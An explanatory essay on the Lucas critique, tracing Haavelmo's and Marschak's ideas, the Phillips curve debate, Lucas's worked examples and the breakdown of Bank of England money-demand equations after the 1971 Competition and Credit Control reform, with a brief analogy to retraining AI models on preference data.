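# The Lucas critique and relationships that break when the measuring institution changes policy

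## Measured relationships, policy rules and the Phillips curve

The Lucas critique challenges the use of past statistical relationships to predict the effects of a new policy. Its best-known statement is Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists who advised governments at the time used relationships such as the one between inflation and unemployment to predict the effects of a tax cut or looser monetary policy. Lucas objected that households and firms base their plans partly on what they expect the government to do. If the government starts to act differently, their plans change too, and a relationship that held for decades may stop holding when policymakers try to use it.

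An institution's policy rule is the formula or settled habit that determines how it acts in each situation. For example, a central bank might always raise interest rates by one point when inflation rises by one point. A policy regime is a period during which an institution follows one policy rule. The Lucas critique concerns predictions about one regime that economists base on data from another.

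### Estimating a relationship

Suppose a driver makes a series of runs on a flat, dry road, records how far the accelerator is pressed and the speed the car reaches each time, and draws a line through the points. The line might show that pressing the pedal one centimetre further adds 25 kilometres an hour. That 25 is a parameter, a number in a model that someone estimates from data. The driver can use it to forecast tomorrow's speed on the same road very well without knowing anything about engines. But if a mechanic fits a different gearbox, the old line can't be used to predict the new speeds, because the 25 depended on the old gearbox as well as everything else under the bonnet.

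The example, without the numbers and the gearbox, comes from the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Haavelmo wrote that the relation between pedal and speed has very little "autonomy", because it holds only as long as many other relations hold too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, since they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others. Haavelmo took the term and many of the ideas from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. He was Frisch's student and assistant, according to Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer's *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach*.

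Haavelmo also defined autonomy more exactly. A relation has greater autonomy the more of an economy's conceivable structures it would hold in. A relation with little autonomy can still persist for decades if nothing happens to upset it, so a good record is weak evidence about what a new policy would do.

Economists would now call the driver's line a reduced-form relationship, meaning a pattern estimated directly from data without separating the behaviour, expectations and policy that produced it. A structural, or policy-invariant, relationship is one whose parameters stay the same when the policy under study changes. A reduced-form relationship is enough for forecasting within a regime, but predicting the effects of a change of regime generally requires a structural one.

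Haavelmo's own economic illustration, which simplifies a theory of the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, shows how badly the two can diverge. Households put their savings in banks and firms borrow from the banks to invest. There is some "normal" interest rate at which lending equals saving. If the banks charge less than that, firms borrow more than households save, and the extra credit drives prices up:

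price growth = *k* × (lending − saving)

A bank that wants to slow inflation should therefore raise its rate. But suppose that for some years the banks also follow a rule of their own. To protect their reserves they raise the rate whenever lending runs ahead of saving, and lower it in the opposite case:

change in interest rate = *c* × (lending − saving)

Combine the two equations and the lending term drops out:

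price growth = (*k*/*c*) × change in interest rate

A statistician who studied those years would find that prices rise when interest rates rise, and the fit might be excellent. But it would be a mistake to conclude that cutting rates would lower inflation, because cuts would raise it. The relationship is misleading because its slope contains *c*, which belongs to the banks' policy rule, so the slope changes as soon as the banks adopt another rule. Haavelmo added that no formal test can pick out the right equation. Two equations of identical form may differ completely in autonomy, and choosing between them takes knowledge of how the economy works.

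Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits Jacob Marschak with the clearest early answer to how economists can evaluate a policy that nobody has tried. In 1953 Marschak considered a sales tax with no precedent. If the government had levied the same tax before, an economist could more or less look up what happened. Without a precedent, the economist needs to know how buyers and sellers each respond to price. Suppose buyers want 100 − 2 × (the price they pay) units and sellers offer 3 × (the price they receive). With no tax, the price is 20 and sales are 60. A tax of 50 per cent makes the buyers' price one and a half times the sellers'. Solving the same two equations then gives a price of about 16.7 for sellers and 25 for buyers, with sales of 50.

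The calculation works because buyers presumably respond to a price rise caused by a tax as they would to any other, so past price changes can stand in for the tax. Where no such link exists, structural equations do not help either. Heckman's example is a tax that changes at random in an economy that has never known that sort of uncertainty. This reasoning draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 remark that we have a problem of knowledge only because the future differs from the past, and can solve it only to the extent that the future resembles the past.

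### From British wages to a menu for governments

The relationship at the centre of the later dispute began as a piece of British economic history. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, started from the idea that employers bid wages up quickly when few people are out of work, while workers resist wage cuts when many are. To check it, Phillips took British figures for 1861 to 1913, sorted the years into six groups by their unemployment rate, averaged each group, and fitted a curve to the six averages. The averaging was meant to cancel out the effect of booms and slumps, since wages rose faster at a given level of unemployment when unemployment was falling than when it was rising. The curve was

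*y* = 9.638 *x*^(−1.394) − 0.900

where *x* is the percentage of workers unemployed and *y* the yearly percentage change in wages. At 2 per cent unemployment it gives wage growth of about 2.8 per cent, at 4 per cent about 0.5, and at 5.5 per cent roughly zero.

The curve impressed readers because it also fit years that Phillips had not used to estimate it. British unemployment averaged 10.94 per cent between 1925 and 1929. At that rate, the pre-war curve implies that wages should have fallen by 0.56 per cent a year, and they fell by 0.60 per cent. Most years from 1950 to 1957 also lay close to the curve once Phillips assumed that wages responded to unemployment seven months later. The exceptions were 1951 and 1952, when a sharp rise in import prices pushed wages up. Assuming that productivity grew by 2 per cent a year, Phillips estimated that prices would be stable with a little under 2½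 per cent unemployed. He described his conclusions as tentative.

Two years later the American economists Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, repeated the exercise for the United States. Their first plot had "points all over the place". The more regular periods suggested that the relation had already shifted once. Early in the century wages had grown in line with productivity at about 3 per cent unemployment, but after 1946 this seemed to require 5 or 6 per cent. They nevertheless converted wage growth into price growth and drew a curve for the years just ahead. On this curve, stable prices would require about 5½ per cent unemployment, while 3 per cent unemployment would mean inflation of about 4½ per cent a year. In the caption they called it a "menu of choice".

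Humphrey (1986), in a history of the idea, writes that the Phillips curve "was widely interpreted as a stable enduring tradeoff". Friedman blamed Samuelson and Solow for this reading in a 2006 conference talk, but Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips Curve*, denies that they presented the curve as stable and exploitable. Schwarzer (2013), in *Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips Curve and the “Menu of Choice”*, agrees that they doubted its long-run stability but finds their paper ambiguous. Their text mostly supports Forder, though a reader who remembered only the diagram would have taken the curve for a fixed set of choices. Samuelson and Solow warned that policy in the next few years might itself shift the curve in either direction. A period of weak demand might lower wage expectations and so improve the available choices, or it might leave behind workers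 whom nobody would hire and make the choices worse.

The menu acquired more authority from the large econometric models of the period, which had contained a trade-off of this sort since a version that Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger published in 1955. Lucas summarises the way economists used such models in one equation:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y stands for the state of the economy in a given period (output, prices, employment and so on), x for policy and other outside influences, ε for random shocks, and θ for the parameters. The economist estimates θ from past data, chooses a future path for x, such as lower taxes for the next five years, and has a computer calculate y period by period. The economist then repeats the calculation with another path for x and compares the results. A "long-run Phillips curve" was a plot of the average inflation and unemployment that these simulations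 produced under a range of hypothetical policies. All the simulations kept θ at the value estimated from past data.

In forecasting, the same economists were less strict. They often re-estimated their equations and made little use of data from before 1947. If an equation had predicted too high for several periods, they lowered its constant term by the average error. Lucas did not think this foolish, and he granted that the models forecast well over short periods. But forecasts that depend on adjusting the constant term are poor evidence that θ is fixed, which the policy simulations required.

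### Why Friedman and Phelps expected the trade-off to vanish

By the late 1960s two economists, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, had predicted that the menu would not last. Workers and employers bargain over money wages, but what they care about is what the money will buy. If prices rise faster than people expected, labour turns out cheaper for firms than either side had intended, and firms hire more. Unemployment falls for as long as the surprise lasts. Once people have come to expect the higher inflation they write it into wages and prices from the start, and the extra hiring stops. In a simple form,

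inflation = expected inflation + *f*(unemployment)

so that each level of expected inflation has a Phillips curve of its own.

Samuelson and Solow's figures illustrate this. Suppose that people expect stable prices and the government pushes unemployment down from 5½ to 3 per cent. Inflation rises to 4½ per cent, as on their menu. Once people expect 4½ per cent, keeping unemployment at 3 per cent requires inflation of 9 per cent, and later 13½. If the government instead lets unemployment return to 5½ per cent, inflation stays at 4½ per cent and unemployment is no lower than when it started. Friedman called the level to which unemployment returns the natural rate. Phelps treated policy as a choice over time, in which low unemployment now leaves the government with worse options later. Both accounts imply that a lasting change in inflation does not change average unemployment. Model builders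 tested this claim by simulation, and according to Lucas it failed in almost all the major models.

Later events fit the prediction better. In the annual averages of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment fell from 6.7 per cent in 1961 to 3.5 per cent in 1969 while consumer price inflation rose from about 1 per cent to about 5½ per cent, roughly as the 1960 curve implied. In 1975, unemployment was 8.5 per cent and inflation was about 9 per cent. In 1979, they were 5.8 per cent and about 11 per cent. Neither pair is close to any point on the curve, although economists still dispute how much of the inflation came from expectations and how much from oil prices and other causes.

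Friedman and Phelps assumed that people adjust their expectations gradually in the light of experience. In 1961, John Muth had proposed a stronger assumption, rational expectations, under which people's forecasts use the available information and match, on average, how the economy behaves. Their forecasts can be wrong in any one year but not in the same direction year after year. This demanding assumption ties forecasts to policy. If the central bank adopts a rule that produces more inflation, people who forecast in Muth's way will come to expect more inflation, and an economist who knows the rule can work out how much they will expect.

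Lucas went beyond the older writers by claiming that people's responses themselves depend on the policy rule, because they are based on forecasts. In Haavelmo's example, the banks change their rule while households and firms respond to interest rates exactly as before, and in Marschak's, the buyers' demand curve stays the same after the tax. Lucas wrote that almost everything in the essay was already implicit in Friedman, Muth and Knight, and in a footnote he added Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch pioneer of economic modelling.

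A company that develops AI models is in a somewhat similar position. It asks people what they want from its models, but many of them already use the models and may have picked up habits and expectations from them. Much of what such companies collect is preference data, records of which of several AI responses people judged better. Retraining means using newly collected data to change or replace a deployed model. A behaviour regime is the way publicly used AI models behave during a given period, the counterpart of a policy regime. If people's judgments depend on the current behaviour regime, retraining on those judgments changes the conditions that produced them, and the new model may suit the public less well than the company had reason to expect.

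## Lucas's argument that a new policy changes the relationship

In the policy simulations of the 1960s, economists varied the path of policy, x, but kept the parameters, θ, at the values they had estimated from past data. Lucas objected that θ largely reflects people's decisions, such as how much households spend out of an extra dollar and how much equipment firms buy when it gets cheaper. People base these decisions on the conditions they expect, so a government that changes those conditions also changes θ.

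Thomas Sargent, who often wrote with Lucas, later compared a change in policy to a change in the rules of football. If the league changes the offside rule, players change how they play, and old measurements of where attackers stand become a poor guide to where they will stand. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, recounts the comparison.

### Policy as a rule

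The standard method allowed policy to follow any path. Lucas thought that this made the decisions behind θ impossible to work out. For example, whether a machine that lasts ten years will be profitable depends on taxes over those ten years. If all anyone knows about future taxes is that they might follow any path, a firm cannot work out whether to buy the machine, and an economist cannot work out what the firm will do. An economist who writes down an equation for investment has therefore already assumed, knowingly or not, that firms hold some view of future taxes. Keeping θ fixed while trying out different tax policies means assuming that firms keep this view whatever the government does.

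Lucas proposed to replace the single equation behind the simulations with two:

xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

The first equation is the policy rule, whose parameters are λ. If a central bank raises interest rates by one point for each point of inflation, that "one" is part of λ. The term η stands for government actions that the rule does not account for. The second equation is the old one, where y is the state of the economy and ε is a random shock, except that θ now depends on λ.

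On this view, a change of policy is a change in λ, and it has two effects. Policy follows a different course because the government now reacts differently to events, and people's behaviour changes because they adapt to the new rule. The standard method captures only the first effect. To capture both, an economist has to know the function θ(λ), but data from one policy regime give only a single point on it. The rest has to come from other regimes or from a theory of how people make the decisions in question.

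Lucas also had to explain why models with this defect forecast so well. He borrowed Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott's suggestion that θ drifts, with each period's value equal to the last plus a small random step. Forecasters facing such drift do best to give old data little weight and correct for recent errors, which is roughly what working forecasters did. But the steps add up, so if each quarter's step has a standard deviation of 0.1, the uncertainty about θ is 0.1 after one quarter and 1.0 after a hundred. A model can therefore forecast the next quarter accurately and still be useless for simulating the next 25 years. Lucas suspected that part of the drift came from people adapting to changes in policy, though he allowed for other causes such as new technology.

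### Household spending

Lucas worked through three examples and began with consumption, where the theory was sound and had an unusually good empirical record. Milton Friedman had proposed that households spend a fixed share of their "permanent income". This is the steady yearly income that would be worth as much to them as the income they actually expect. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. Then

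permanent income = (1 − *d*) × (income now + *d* × income expected next year + *d*² × income expected the year after + …)

To use this formula, a household has to forecast its income. John Muth worked out the conditions under which a very simple forecast is also the best one. Suppose that some changes in income last, like a promotion, while others are gone within the year, like a bonus, and that the household sees only the total. Its best forecast is then the same for every future year, a weighted average of its income so far:

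forecast = (1 − *w*) × (income now + *w* × last year's income + *w*² × income the year before + …)

If *w* is 0.6, the current year has a weight of 0.4, last year 0.24, the year before 0.144, and so on. Putting the forecast into Friedman's formula gives

permanent income = (1 − *d*) × income now + *d* × forecast

An economist who watched such households for many years would find that this equation described their spending very well, whether the economist had derived it from theory or found it by trial and error.

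Now suppose that the government announces an extra $1,000 a year for every household, for good. Permanent income rises by $1,000 at once. If households spend 90 per cent of permanent income, they spend $900 more. An economist who relies on the old equation adds $1,000 to current income, but the forecast in the equation is an average over past years and rises by only $400. With *d* at 0.95, the predicted rise in permanent income is

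0.05 × $1,000 + 0.95 × $400 = $430

and the predicted rise in spending is $387. This is 43 per cent of the true response. The old equation gives the supplement the weight that households used to give to any unexplained extra $1,000, much of which usually turned out to be temporary.

In this case the error shrinks. After *n* payments the prediction is a fraction 1 − *d* × *w*ⁿ of the true response, which is 66 per cent in the second year, 79 in the third and 93 in the fifth. Lucas showed that such errors need not disappear in the long run. If the supplement grows by 2 per cent a year, households take the future growth into account from the start, and an average of past incomes never catches up. On the same figures, the prediction settles at about 60 per cent of the true response. If households know that a payment is one-off, the old equation overestimates the response. Each dollar adds only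 5 cents to permanent income, while the equation predicts 43 cents.

So far *w* has remained the right weight for a household's ordinary income. The households simply know something about the supplement that past incomes do not reveal. Lucas also considered a policy that changes *w* itself. Suppose that the government adds a random amount to income each year, sometimes positive and sometimes negative, with an average of zero, and that everyone knows this. Muth's result can be rearranged to show what determines the weight:

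(1 − *w*)² / *w* = variance of the lasting changes / variance of the temporary changes

When *w* is 0.6, both sides equal about 0.27. If the policy doubles the variance of the temporary changes, the right-hand side halves and *w* rises to about 0.70. Any one year's income is now a less reliable guide to future income, so households raise their estimate of permanent income by 34 cents for an extra dollar, instead of 43 cents.

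The policy change makes incomes swing more and makes households respond less to each swing. The old equation accounts only for the larger swings, so it overstates how much spending will fluctuate, and the error does not fade with time. In the notation of the general argument, λ includes the variance that the government adds, θ includes the weight *w*, and Muth's formula gives the function that links the two.

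### A tax credit that comes and goes

An investment tax credit allows a firm to subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how American tax policies, including the credit that began in 1962, affected purchases of equipment. Lucas described their work as the best of its kind. But they treated every tax change as permanent. A government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to think it is temporary, because firms bring their purchases forward only if they expect the credit to end.

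The size of the mistake follows from the cost of using a machine for one year. Suppose that a new machine costs $100, that the firm's capital costs it 14 per cent a year and that equipment loses 15 per cent of its value each year. A firm that buys the machine, uses it for a year and sells what remains bears a cost, in next year's money, of

1.14 × (price now, less any credit) − 0.85 × (price expected next year, less any credit)

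The credit appears in the second term because it also lowers the resale value of used equipment. Buyers will not pay full price for a used machine when the government subsidises new ones. With no credit now or later, the cost is $114 − $85 = $29. The table gives the cost under three policies, each with a 10 per cent credit.

| How the credit works | Cost in a year without it | Cost in a year with it | Difference |
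|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects it, but once it starts it is permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| It lasts one year at a time and returns after five years on average | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| It is available every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

A permanent credit of $10 lowers the yearly cost by only $2.90, because the firm gives most of it back when it sells. A credit that will be gone next year leaves the resale value intact, so a firm that buys now keeps the whole benefit. In Lucas's model the amount of equipment that firms want rises in proportion to the fall in cost. Switching on the every-other-year credit therefore has about 7 times the effect of a permanent one, and the more realistic policy in the middle row has about 4.5 times the effect. In general the ratio is

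[1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − *δ*)] / (*r* + *δ*)

where *r* is the cost of capital and *δ* the rate of depreciation. The other two symbols are the chances that the credit will be available next year, *q* if it is unavailable now and *p* if it is available now. The two probabilities describe the policy rule, so firms respond to the same $10 quite differently under different rules.

Part of the difference behind these ratios comes from the years without the credit, when firms hold back because they are waiting for it to return. In the bottom row, the cost in such a year is $37.50, which is $8.50 more than if the credit had never existed, and this accounts for over two-fifths of the $19.90. Lucas pointed out that his formula compares years within one regime and does not measure the effect of introducing the regime. In the model, firms also adjust fully within a year. *Investment Tax Credit* (1978),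 a later review of the research by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, puts the time before investment responds significantly at about two to four years. Lucas granted that slower adjustment would probably lower the ratio. The figures are good evidence that expectations matter a great deal to the result, but they do not reliably show what the American credit achieved.

American firms had reason to wonder how long each version of the investment credit would last. Congress created it in 1962, suspended it in 1966, restored it in 1967, repealed it in 1969, brought it back in 1971 and raised it in 1975. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Investment Credit and Accelerated Depreciation* (1966), the suspension was to run from October 1966 to the end of 1967, but it lasted five months. When Congress was preparing to restore the credit, the committee objected that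 the terms passed by the House "might dilute the effectiveness of future temporary tax measures", and it continued to deny the credit for equipment that firms had ordered during the suspension. The committee was worried about what firms would expect the next time, which the standard calculation left out.

Lucas wrote that to estimate the effect of the 1962 investment tax credit properly, one would have to know what rule firms believed governed it. Because the credit was new, firms may not have had any definite belief, so the task might be impossible. He was much more hopeful about estimating the effect of a credit that turned on and off under a stable, well-understood formula in the tax code.

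### Sellers who see only their own prices

In the third example, a Phillips curve arises from a mistake that sellers cannot avoid. Lucas imagined many separate markets. A seller in one of them sees today's price there and knows from experience what general level of prices to expect, but cannot see today's prices elsewhere. If the price is higher than the seller expected, demand may have shifted towards this market, which would make it profitable to produce more. Or all prices may have risen, in which case the seller would gain nothing by producing more, because the things the seller buys cost more as well.

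The best the seller can do is to divide the surprise according to how often each explanation has been right in the past. The share to put down to the seller's own market is

*h* = var(relative prices) / (var(relative prices) + var(general prices))

where the first variance measures how much individual markets move against the average, and the second how much the general price level departs from what people expected.

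Take a relative-price variance of 4 and a general variance of 1, so that *h* is 0.8. Suppose that an unexpected expansion of the money supply makes all prices 5 per cent higher than people had expected. Sellers everywhere put 4 points of this down to their own market and produce more. Ordinary differences between markets cancel out across the economy, but this error does not, because everybody makes it at the same time. Total output rises:

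output above normal = *h* × *b* × (price level − expected price level)

Here *b* is how strongly sellers respond when they believe their own price has risen relative to others. Lucas expected *b* to be fairly stable because it depends on things such as how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more one year and less the next.

The share *h* is less stable, because monetary policy affects it. If policy becomes erratic and the general variance rises from 1 to 12, *h* falls from 0.8 to 4/16, or 0.25. Sellers now attribute only 1.25 points of a 5 per cent surprise to their own market, and the same surprise produces less than a third as much extra output as before. A government that often uses surprises to raise output therefore weakens the relationship it relies on. Lucas had looked for this pattern across countries in a 1973 paper.

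Steady inflation fails for a different reason. Suppose that inflation has averaged 2 per cent a year, with unpredictable ups and downs, and that people expect 2 per cent. If *h* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, then

output above normal = 0.4 × (inflation − 2)

An economist who plots output against inflation will find a steady slope of 0.4, and may conclude that inflation of 6 per cent would raise output by 1.6 per cent. But if the government adopts a policy of 6 per cent inflation and people know it, they expect 6 per cent, and the 2 in the equation becomes a 6. This shifts the curve without changing its slope, and average output stays the same.

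The example also explains why simulations had seemed to refute Friedman and Phelps, who held that lasting inflation leaves average unemployment unchanged. Suppose inflation is persistent, so people expect half of last year's rate to carry over into this year. Only the difference between actual inflation and that forecast surprises them. In the data, output will then rise by 0.4 for each point of this year's inflation and fall by 0.2 for each point of last year's. Model builders added such coefficients together to get the "long-run" effect of inflation, here 0.2, and concluded that permanent inflation raises output permanently. In this economy it does not, because the −0.2 reflects how people forecast when inflation tended to fade by half each year, and they would forecast differently if the government made higher inflation permanent. Lucas argued that the simulations could not test the theory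 because they assumed that people's way of forecasting would stay the same.

Lucas's account of why surprises raise output has not lasted as well as his general argument. Laidler (2024) writes in *Lucas (1972) a personal view from the wrong side* that the account lost its central place in macroeconomics within a decade because of empirical difficulties, while the method behind it still dominates the field. The critique requires only that decisions depend on what people expect of policy and that these expectations change when policy does, so it does not depend on sellers confusing two kinds of price change.

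### Announced and unannounced changes

For short-term forecasting, Lucas considered the critique to be of "only occasional significance", since people usually adapt slowly to a new policy.

One of the exceptions is an explicitly temporary tax. The Senate Finance Committee's *Act Temporarily Continuing Surcharge and Excises, Repealing Investment Credit, Etc* (1969) concerns a bill that extended an income tax surcharge for a limited period to restrain inflation. On the figures in the consumption example, a surcharge of $100 that households know will last one year lowers their permanent income by $5, while the old equation predicts that their spending will fall by $43. Households spend nearly as much as before, even though their after-tax income is smaller. The old relationship between income and spending breaks as soon as the tax takes effect, so even a forecast for the next quarter is wrong.

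Lucas also rejected some advisers' hope of avoiding the problem by judging each policy only on its effects over the next few quarters. Forecasts based on econometric Phillips curves had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed from it. A slow change in people's behaviour is still a consequence of the policy, and a government that looks only a few quarters ahead never takes it into account.

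Over longer horizons, whether economists can forecast the effects of a new policy depends on how the government introduces it. If the government announces and explains a new rule, economists can hope to work out how people will respond. If it makes a series of decisions that follow no announced pattern, people discover the new policy only gradually. At first they may notice only that policy has become less predictable. In the Phillips curve example, if a government raised inflation without saying so, the curve might grow flatter because prices had become more erratic, well before people came to expect higher average inflation. Lucas thought behaviour would change in such cases too, but in ways economists could not forecast.

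Lucas preferred to compare rules because of this difference. He knew of no theoretical reason why capable officials, free to decide as they saw fit, could not do better than any fixed rule. But he argued that nobody could establish from evidence that they would, because nobody can predict how people will respond to decisions that follow no pattern.

Lucas (1980), in *Rules, Discretion, and the Role of the Economic Advisor*, applied this argument to the question in his conference session's title, which was what macroeconomic policy should have been in 1974 and 1975. He declined to answer. The question would make sense if households and firms had fixed responses that an economist could look up, or if an economist knew what people had expected in those years and how each alternative policy would have changed their expectations. Lucas did not believe anyone could seriously claim either.

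In the same essay Lucas endorsed a version of Friedman's programme, with money growth of 4 per cent a year and tax rates that do not respond to booms and slumps. This endorsement goes well beyond the critique, because it also rests on the judgment that economists understand business cycles too poorly to do better. Lucas acknowledged that rational expectations could not determine which rule was best. John Taylor had already built a model in which a monetary rule that responds to the state of the economy performs better than fixed money growth. Economists can analyse such a rule just as well as fixed money growth, provided people understand it.

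Lucas ended the 1976 essay by remarking that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence", and added that this suits a preference for democratic decisions. This argument for openness is practical, because a government that chooses to surprise people gives up much of its ability to predict what they will do.

People also have to believe the announcement. Lucas (1996), in *Nobel Lecture*, discussed Sargent's study of the reforms that ended four European hyperinflations after the First World War. Governments drastically cut the growth of the money supply, yet output fell little, if at all, by historical standards. Sargent argued that people had seen the reforms coming and expected them to last, because they could see the governments putting their budgets in order. Friedman and Schwartz, by contrast, found that every large contraction of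 the money supply in the United States between 1867 and 1960 went together with a depression. The cases are not strictly comparable, since the American money supply shrank while in the European reforms only its growth slowed, but they fit the idea that the effect of a monetary change depends on whether people expected it.

### People who do not notice the change

Early critics of Lucas's argument objected that most people pay little attention to economic policy. The economist Franklin Fisher remarked that even if a government cannot fool all of the people all of the time, it may be able to fool all of them some of the time. Lucas agreed, but thought this did not support the standard method. An economist can work out how people will respond to a policy they understand, but has no clear way to do so when the government has deceived them, and no reason to trust the old equation in that case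 either.

The old relationship continues to hold for households that do not know about the new policy, for as long as they remain unaware. A household that finds an extra $1,000 in its account, but has not heard that the supplement is permanent, will forecast its income as it always has. Its spending will rise by 43 per cent of the full response, as the old equation predicts. If half of all households know about the policy, spending in the first year rises by 71.5 per cent of the full response, and the old equation predicts about three-fifths of that rise. The size of the error depends on how many households know, a number that Lucas's theory does not provide.

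Several of Lucas's opponents took roughly this position. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that the French economist Edmond Malinvaud expected people to consider a policy change only when it affected them directly. Malinvaud accepted the reasoning but complained that Lucas's small models "showed no more than a possibility". The American economist Franco Modigliani likewise said that he objected to the applications and not the principle.

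Lucas summed up his essay as a syllogism. Economic models consist of people's best decision rules, these rules change when the conditions that matter to the decision change, and so any change in policy will alter the models. This argument has a gap, because it doesn't establish how much the models will change. A policy that few people notice, or that matters little to them, may alter a model so slightly that the old version remains good enough. Lucas went too far when he wrote that simulations could "in principle, provide no useful information". The simulation of the permanent supplement had the right sign from the start and was nearly right by the fifth year. But an economist who had only the old equation could not have known this. The same equation overstates the response to a one-off payment more than eightfold, and the past data don't show which error to expect.

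Lucas gave a better reply elsewhere in the essay. He denied that he was crediting people with "unnatural powers of instantly divining" the government's policy. He claimed that economists can predict how people will respond to a policy only when they have good reason to think the public sees it the same way they do. If the public is partly unaware of the policy, a prediction has to account for how unaware it is and how soon that will change. Someone who defends the old equation by saying that people do not notice policy is predicting that they will not notice the new one, and past data from a single regime contain little evidence for that.

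Modigliani and Benjamin Friedman complained that models with rational expectations leave out the period in which people find out what the policy is. They argued that such models describe only the long run and are of little use to a government. Lucas and Sargent answered in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* that they had assumed for convenience that people were well informed. An economist can instead model people who revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, and whose behaviour therefore changes gradually. The difficulty is that the economist has to specify people's initial beliefs. Lucas and Sargent conceded that hardly anyone had yet applied such a model successfully, but added that the older models contained no account of learning either.

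Because people take time to learn about a new policy, the relationship breaks gradually, and it is hard to predict when. This delay matters a lot to a government forecasting next year. It is less reassuring to a government that plans to keep a policy for decades, because people learn from the policy itself. After ten years of 6 per cent inflation, people will expect it without an announcement. For the same reason, Lucas and Sargent denied that a government could improve the economy by systematically misinforming people.

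Lucas and Sargent also accepted that it is "an empirical, not a theoretical" question whether a particular model's parameters stay the same when policy changes. They would have doubted the importance of their own objections if the older models' parameters had stayed stable through large changes in policy.

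## What happened when Britain targeted its own money measure

Bank of England economists had estimated equations for how much money people in Britain wanted to hold. In the early 1970s, a reform the Bank had pressed for changed how banks competed for that money. One of the equations became inaccurate in the first quarter under the new rules and remained so for most of the next two years.

### How much money people want to hold

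Money in these equations means cash and bank deposits. Narrow money, which the Bank labelled M1, excludes time deposits, which earn interest but which customers cannot spend on demand. Broad money, or M3, includes them. People hold money because it is convenient for payments, but they give up the interest they could earn on other assets. A money-demand equation therefore relates the amount of money people hold to income, prices and interest rates.

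Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, the Bank's 1974 study, estimated this equation for broad money from figures for 1963 to 1971:

log *M* = constant + 0.162 log *Y* + 0.359 log *P* − 0.513 log(1 + *r*) + 0.641 log *M*₋₁

Here *M* is broad money and *M*₋₁ is broad money a quarter earlier. *Y* is total spending adjusted for inflation, used as a proxy for income, *P* is the price level, and *r* is the interest rate on three-month loans to local authorities, a typical alternative to a bank deposit. The last term allows for slow adjustment. Each quarter people close about 36 per cent of the gap between the money they have and the money they want. If real income rises by 1 per cent, they hold 0.16 per cent more money in the same quarter and eventually 0.45 per cent more (0.162 divided by 0.359). If the interest rate rises by a tenth, say from 6 to 6.6 per cent, they eventually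 hold about 0.9 per cent less.

The Bank had practical uses for such equations. Figures for money and interest rates arrive much sooner than figures for national income, so an economist who trusts the equation can use the earlier figures to estimate national income. The equation also shows which combinations of money growth and interest rates a government can have at the same time.

Around 1970, estimates of the demand for money looked reasonably trustworthy. Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money*, reviewed the American and British estimates and found "a fair similarity and constancy" in them. But the range was wide. A rise in interest rates from 4 to 4.4 per cent would cut British money holdings by £1,500 million on the highest estimates and by £150 million on the lowest. They also warned that the link between money and interest rates was neither especially strong nor stable.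 Price, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, was more confident. He fitted separate equations for persons and companies and judged them accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

Price's article appeared in March 1972 and used data up to the end of 1970. The rules that governed British banks throughout the period it covered had ended six months before it was published.

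### What the 1971 reform did to deposits

Under the old rules, the big high-street banks, known as the clearing banks, had little reason to compete for deposits. They ran an officially supported cartel that fixed the interest on deposit accounts at 2 percentage points below Bank rate, the Bank of England's official rate. The Bank also put ceilings on lending, so a bank that attracted more deposits could not freely lend them out and gained little by paying more for them. Smaller banks outside the cartel bid for large deposits, and business had been drifting both to them and out of the banking system.

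The Bank published its plan, *Competition and Credit Control*, in May 1971. The new system began in September and ended both the ceilings and the cartel. It required all banks to hold reserve assets worth 12½ per cent of their deposits, and the authorities meant to restrain credit mainly through interest rates.

Banks could now lend as much as they could fund, so it was worth paying for extra deposits. The clearing banks began to offer market rates on large sums and to issue certificates of deposit, which are receipts for large deposits that the holder can sell before the deposit falls due. A company treasurer who had been lending spare cash to a local authority could now earn a similar return at a bank. When the treasurer moved the cash, broad money tended to rise, although the company was no richer and had no plans to spend more. Certificates of deposit held outside the banks rose from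 about £420 million in September 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972.

Competition also narrowed the margin between banks' lending and deposit rates. Goodhart (2014), a Bank economist who worked on the reform, recalls in his memoir of it, *Competition and Credit Control*, that banks bid up deposit rates and held lending rates down to win business. At times the margin turned negative for the best customers. If a large company could borrow £10 million at 10 per cent and deposit it at 10.5 per cent, it would make £50,000 a year. Broad money would rise by £10 million, but nothing else in the economy would change. People in the City of London, Britain's financial district, called this practice round-tripping.

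One of the Bank's new controls, the power to call for "special deposits", narrowed the margin further. A call obliged the banks to lodge money with the Bank and was supposed to leave them short of funds, but they responded by bidding harder for deposits.

Economists had left the margin between lending and deposit rates out of their equations because the cartel had kept it constant throughout the period their data covered.

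### Ten quarters of forecasts

Hacche used equations estimated on data up to September 1971 to forecast the next ten quarters. The test was lenient because each forecast started from the true figure for the previous quarter, so errors could not accumulate. The equation for broad money still forecast too little growth in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty. The forecasts for companies' holdings of broad money were also too low in nine quarters, and the one for the third quarter of 1973 was off by more than 11 per cent.

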